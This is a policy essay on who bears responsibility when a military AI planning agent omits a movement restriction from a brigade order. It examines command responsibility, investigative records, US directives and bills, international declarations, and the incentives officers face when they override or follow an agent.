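Responsibility has a wider meaning in a headquarters than in a courtroom. A general can remove a brigade commander because the brigade failed, without proving that the commander did anything wrong. But to convict an officer of dereliction of duty under US military law, a prosecutor has to prove that the officer had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether on purpose, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency.

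In international law, *command responsibility* means a commander's criminal liability for crimes that subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable only if he or she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known in the circumstances that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. The United States has not joined the court, but an American military commission applied an early version of the doctrine after the Second World War.

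The doctrine of command responsibility has little to do with most planning mistakes, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A language model agent can't commit a crime, and an officer who sends a company down the wrong road by honest mistake hasn't committed one. The doctrine could apply if soldiers carried out an unlawful attack from a machine-drafted plan and the commander had ignored signs that they would.

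The idea of what an officer should have known applies much more widely. Suppose testers found that an agent often misses restrictions in annexes, and the division warned every brigade. A commander who then let the staff use the agent without an extra check would have a weak defence. The commander would have a much better defence if the supplier had changed the model the week before without telling anyone.

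Approval by several officers complicates this. A commander can't read every annex and has to rely on the staff, so three earlier approvals are normally good reason to trust a draft. Those approvals are a much weaker reason if the commander knows each officer had six minutes to read it.

### A missing restriction

Suppose the division intends to shell a wood behind the ford between two and four in the morning, in case enemy scouts have crossed the river. An annex to its order forbids all movement in the wood during those hours. The brigade's agent drafts an order that omits the restriction and sends the reserve company through the wood at three. The planner checks the tasks and timings but never opens the annex. The operations officer and the executive officer approve the draft, the commander signs it, and the division's shells wound eleven soldiers.

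Investigators would need to find out where the restriction disappeared.

| What went wrong | Record that would show it | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The division added the restriction late and nobody loaded the change | Dated list of the files the agent could search | The brigade's staff |
| The search never fetched the annex | Log of searches and the passages they returned | The programme office, which bought and tested the system |
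| The model received the annex but left the restriction out | Full text of the prompt and the output, with the model's version | The supplier and the programme office |
| The agent's instructions asked for tasks but not restrictions | Saved instructions, with their author and date | Whoever wrote and approved the instructions |
| The draft contained the restriction and an officer deleted it | Every version of the order, with the editors' names | That officer |

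Without these records, all five cases look the same, because the only evidence is a signed order with a restriction missing. The planner, who was the last person to work on the details, would probably get most of the blame.

Investigators could ask the planner whether the job included comparing the draft with the annexes, and how much time there was to do it. They could ask the operations officer and the executive officer what each thought the other had checked. The commander would have to explain who was supposed to validate the order, and whether the staff had reported similar omissions in training. The programme office should be able to say how often the agent missed restrictions in tests, what rate the office accepted and whether it told the brigades. The supplier should be able to say whether it knew of the fault or had recently changed the model.

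The officers could lose their posts or face a court-martial, while the supplier might lose some business. The wounded soldiers would have little chance in an American court. Supreme Court decisions bar them from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service, and protect contractors from many claims over faulty designs. This protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The Court set those conditions in a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, and it is uncertain how judges would apply them to a language model, which nobody can specify so precisely.

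### Records that could answer the questions

A transcript of the agent's work would show that it omitted the restriction, but not whether anyone could have expected it to. Investigators could find out by rerunning the task many times. If the agent omits the restriction in 30 of 100 runs, even a short test should have exposed the fault. If it does so once in 1,000 runs, a test with 100 similar orders would have had only about a 10 percent chance of exposing it, and calling the testers negligent would be harsh.

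Rerunning the task requires the same model, instructions, settings and files. The Pentagon plans to change models often, so the brigade might have moved to another one before the investigation began. Contracts would have to require suppliers to keep retired versions available.

The record of an approval needs more than a name and a time. A signature shows that a planner accepted the draft, but a log of opened documents could show that they never opened an annex. Planners might see such a log as surveillance, and it wouldn't prove that they read what they opened. But it might also be a planner's best defence if it showed that they had approved nine other documents in the same hour and so had little time to check this one.

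Army rules already cover prompts and outputs. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan, who studies military AI at the Canadian research institute CIGI, calls for much broader records that outsiders can review. These would cover the decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers make throughout a system's life. Armed forces would have to keep much of this secret, but they could open it to a security-cleared inspector from outside the chain of command.

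The supplier's own test results may be harder to get. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress have proposed making "government purpose rights" the default in defence contracts. These rights let the government use a supplier's technical data for its own purposes and share it with other contractors. They could help investigators, but Field notes that the Senate's version doesn't address how they would extend to subcontractors. The company that trained the model may well be a subcontractor, as when a headquarters uses a language model through Maven.

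### American rules now in force

The Pentagon's best-known policy on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that these systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The directive doesn't cover an agent that drafts the order for a river defence, because the agent isn't a weapon system.

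The directive's January 2023 text may also be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive.

The memorandum covers planning tools because it applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as preserving clear lines of accountability. But the clause that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" is about free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't address who answers for a missing restriction, so that still depends on the older rules on command.

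Other parts of the memorandum would help an investigator more. One directs agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. If the Pentagon enforces this, someone in government should know which model the brigade was using and when it changed. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating AI within 120 days, and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations.

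The memorandum may also shift responsibility from suppliers to the government. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use", the demand behind the dispute with Anthropic. A supplier that can't refuse a use can fairly argue that it shouldn't answer for the decision to use its model that way, but it should still answer for faults it concealed.

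Congress has passed one relevant law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the law requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, department-wide guidelines for buying future models, and a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI. A framework like this could require the programme office to test for missing restrictions, but it doesn't establish who is at fault when the office tests badly.

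*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for much of this work, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. The division's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because officials were busy writing guidance on generative AI. In a separate review of AI purchases, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from them systematically, and the department agreed. Until that requirement is in place, a programme office may buy an agent without knowing that another office has already found it drops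 restrictions.

### Bills that would reach planning tools

The House defence bill for fiscal year 2027 comes closest to covering the river case. It would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that is "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force in operations. The clause explicitly includes operational planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute in Washington called this a "big change".

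The word "intended" could leave a gap in the clause's coverage. A planning agent built for a brigade clearly fits the clause, but GenAI.mil is a general service. If a captain uses it to build an agent that extracts tasks from orders, the Pentagon could argue that nobody intended the underlying service to influence decisions about force. A rule based on how people use a tool would be harder to avoid but also harder to enforce, because users have built hundreds of thousands of agents.

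The Senate committee's bill gives more detail about control but less about planning. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The systems would have to permit supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records wouldn't explain why an order lost a restriction on movement. The bill's proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses might be more useful if it includes planning errors.

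The scope of such bills depends on small differences in wording. In one Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, the title of a section refers to a requirement for autonomous weapon systems, but the duty in that section covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates. That could include an agent that drafts orders. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee draft's wording on responsibility as applying to lethal force.

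Another proposal, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee, has the most demanding definition of human control, although it concerns the Pentagon's lawyers. It defines a human-in-the-loop system as one that requires human review, judgment and approval at each material decision point. Besides the commander's signature on the finished order, that standard would require someone to approve the agent's list of restrictions before the agent planned the reserve's route. A person would have had the best chance of noticing the omission at that point.

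None of these proposals was law in the autumn. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act. The two chambers would have to agree on one text, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate committee also adopted an amendment that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. According to Small Wars Journal, the amendment would effectively override the rewrite the president ordered.

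### British and international texts

In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that international debate has focused on autonomous weapons and neglected software that informs people's decisions. Several newer texts cover such software, at least in general terms.

| Text | What it adds | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023), led by the United States | States should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Defence personnel should be able to audit its methods and documentation. | Political commitment |
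| JSP 936 (2024), British defence ministry | Rules for AI across defence, including senior officers responsible for its ethical use | Internal policy, not a statute |
| Positions of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | AI should support the people who make decisions, not replace them. States should adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons. | Recommendations |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI (December 2024) | International law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life | Not binding |
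| Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit on military AI in Seoul (2024) | People remain responsible and accountable, and can't transfer this to machines | Not binding |

The Political Declaration's training provision fits the river case best because it covers both the people who approve the use of AI and those who operate it. The commander and the planner would both need training. But a state can satisfy the provision with a short course and still give the planner only six minutes to check an order.

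Agreement on stronger rules looks distant. The United States and China did not join the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Marijan describes a broad consensus at the United Nations that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, but thinks states find this easier to affirm than to carry out. None of the texts in the table divides responsibility between a planner who missed a restriction and a supplier whose model left it out.

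### The signature or the design

Placing responsibility on the officer who signs the plan has practical advantages. Everyone knows who is responsible before the operation begins, and the officer has a strong reason to have the plan checked. If responsibility were spread among hundreds of engineers, testers and officials, each might assume someone else would catch any mistakes.

But an officer can't inspect a model's training, and the threat of punishment won't help anyone find a fault that can't be seen from a headquarters. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. Marijan also traces accountability to the choice of data, the testing and the incentives for speed.

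Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes this furthest in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat may involve a white van. If they act on every white van, they will kill innocent people, but if they wait for certainty, they will miss real attacks. Santoro thinks leaders should decide in advance how to balance those errors and have engineers build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing rather than serve as the main safeguard against each wrong decision.

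Critics object that combat is too varied for a model to handle. Santoro answers that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a frightened and tired soldier is unlikely to do better. That is a good reply when the soldier and the model have the same information and only seconds to decide. It is weaker for planning, because an officer with several hours can call the division or send an engineer to measure a ford. An agent may also write a confident plan without information that an officer could tell was missing.

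Even so, the missing restriction is a good case for Santoro's view. Suppose an order contains 40 restrictions, the agent omits each one 1 percent of the time, and the planner catches 80 percent of the omissions. About 8 percent of orders would go out with a restriction missing. Halving the agent's omission rate or raising the planner's catch rate to 90 percent would cut that to about 4 percent. But a better agent would help every brigade at once, while every new planner would need the training. Better still, ordinary software could check each planned movement against the division's restrictions and block the order if any movement conflicted with them.

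Engineers designing a system years in advance can't settle how much risk to accept in one particular mission. Santoro's advice to decide on trade-offs early still applies, but the right time is when the commander approves the criteria, a few hours before the plan is finished.

Santoro also addresses the fear that nobody will be accountable. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed established procedures would be held less responsible than one who ignored a known fault. This would work only if the armed forces kept the records needed to tell these cases apart and testers had the resources to do their work. The Senate bill would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget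 request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Blaming the programme office for poor testing needn't reduce the commander's responsibility. If the commander never assigned anyone to check restrictions and the office never tested for them, they made separate mistakes. It probably makes sense to keep the commander fully responsible and add enforceable duties for the people who design, test and buy the software.

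Investigators may also trace the fault to outdated information rather than to the signature or the software's design. After a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people in 2026, public attention quickly turned to AI-assisted targeting. Marijan writes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence as the likely cause. In the river case, too, the agent might have worked correctly from an old copy of the division's order.

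### The price of overriding the machine

A commander who rejects an agent's advice and fails may look reckless, while one who follows it and fails can claim to have used the best tool available. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AI could therefore become a shield against personal accountability. This differs from automation bias because an officer who is fairly sure the agent is wrong might still follow it to protect a career.

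Suppose either the agent or the officer is right, and the officer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the agent is wrong. Overriding it gives the better chance of success. But if a failed override brings twice as much blame as a failure after following the agent, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the agent. More generally, if a failed override brings *b* times as much blame, such an officer would override only when the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds *b* ÷ (1 + *b*). That is 67 percent when *b* is 2 and 75 percent when *b* is 3.

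Hay's argument is plausible, but Hay cites no case in which a military inquiry treated an override more harshly. The main evidence is research in which people who relied heavily on AI took less ownership of their decisions. The opposite incentive is also possible. After a widely reported disaster involving a machine-drafted plan, inquiries might treat any officer who followed an agent as lazy, and officers might reject good advice to protect themselves. In the river case, the agent's omission would be a poor excuse for a planner whose job was to open the annex.

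Armed forces could reduce both incentives by judging officers on what they knew and did at the time instead of on the result. If a headquarters demands a written reason only from officers who override the agent, following it becomes easier as well as safer. Asking for a one-sentence reason in both cases, at least for important decisions, would remove the difference in paperwork and leave investigators a record of the officer's reasoning.

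If investigators use the logs mainly to find someone to punish, officers may discuss their doubts where the system can't record them, and a planner who catches a missing restriction just in time may keep quiet about it. The Senate's proposed repository would collect more near misses if officers could report honest mistakes without punishment, with exceptions for recklessness and concealment. If another brigade had reported the same omission a month earlier, the planner at the river might have known to open the annex.
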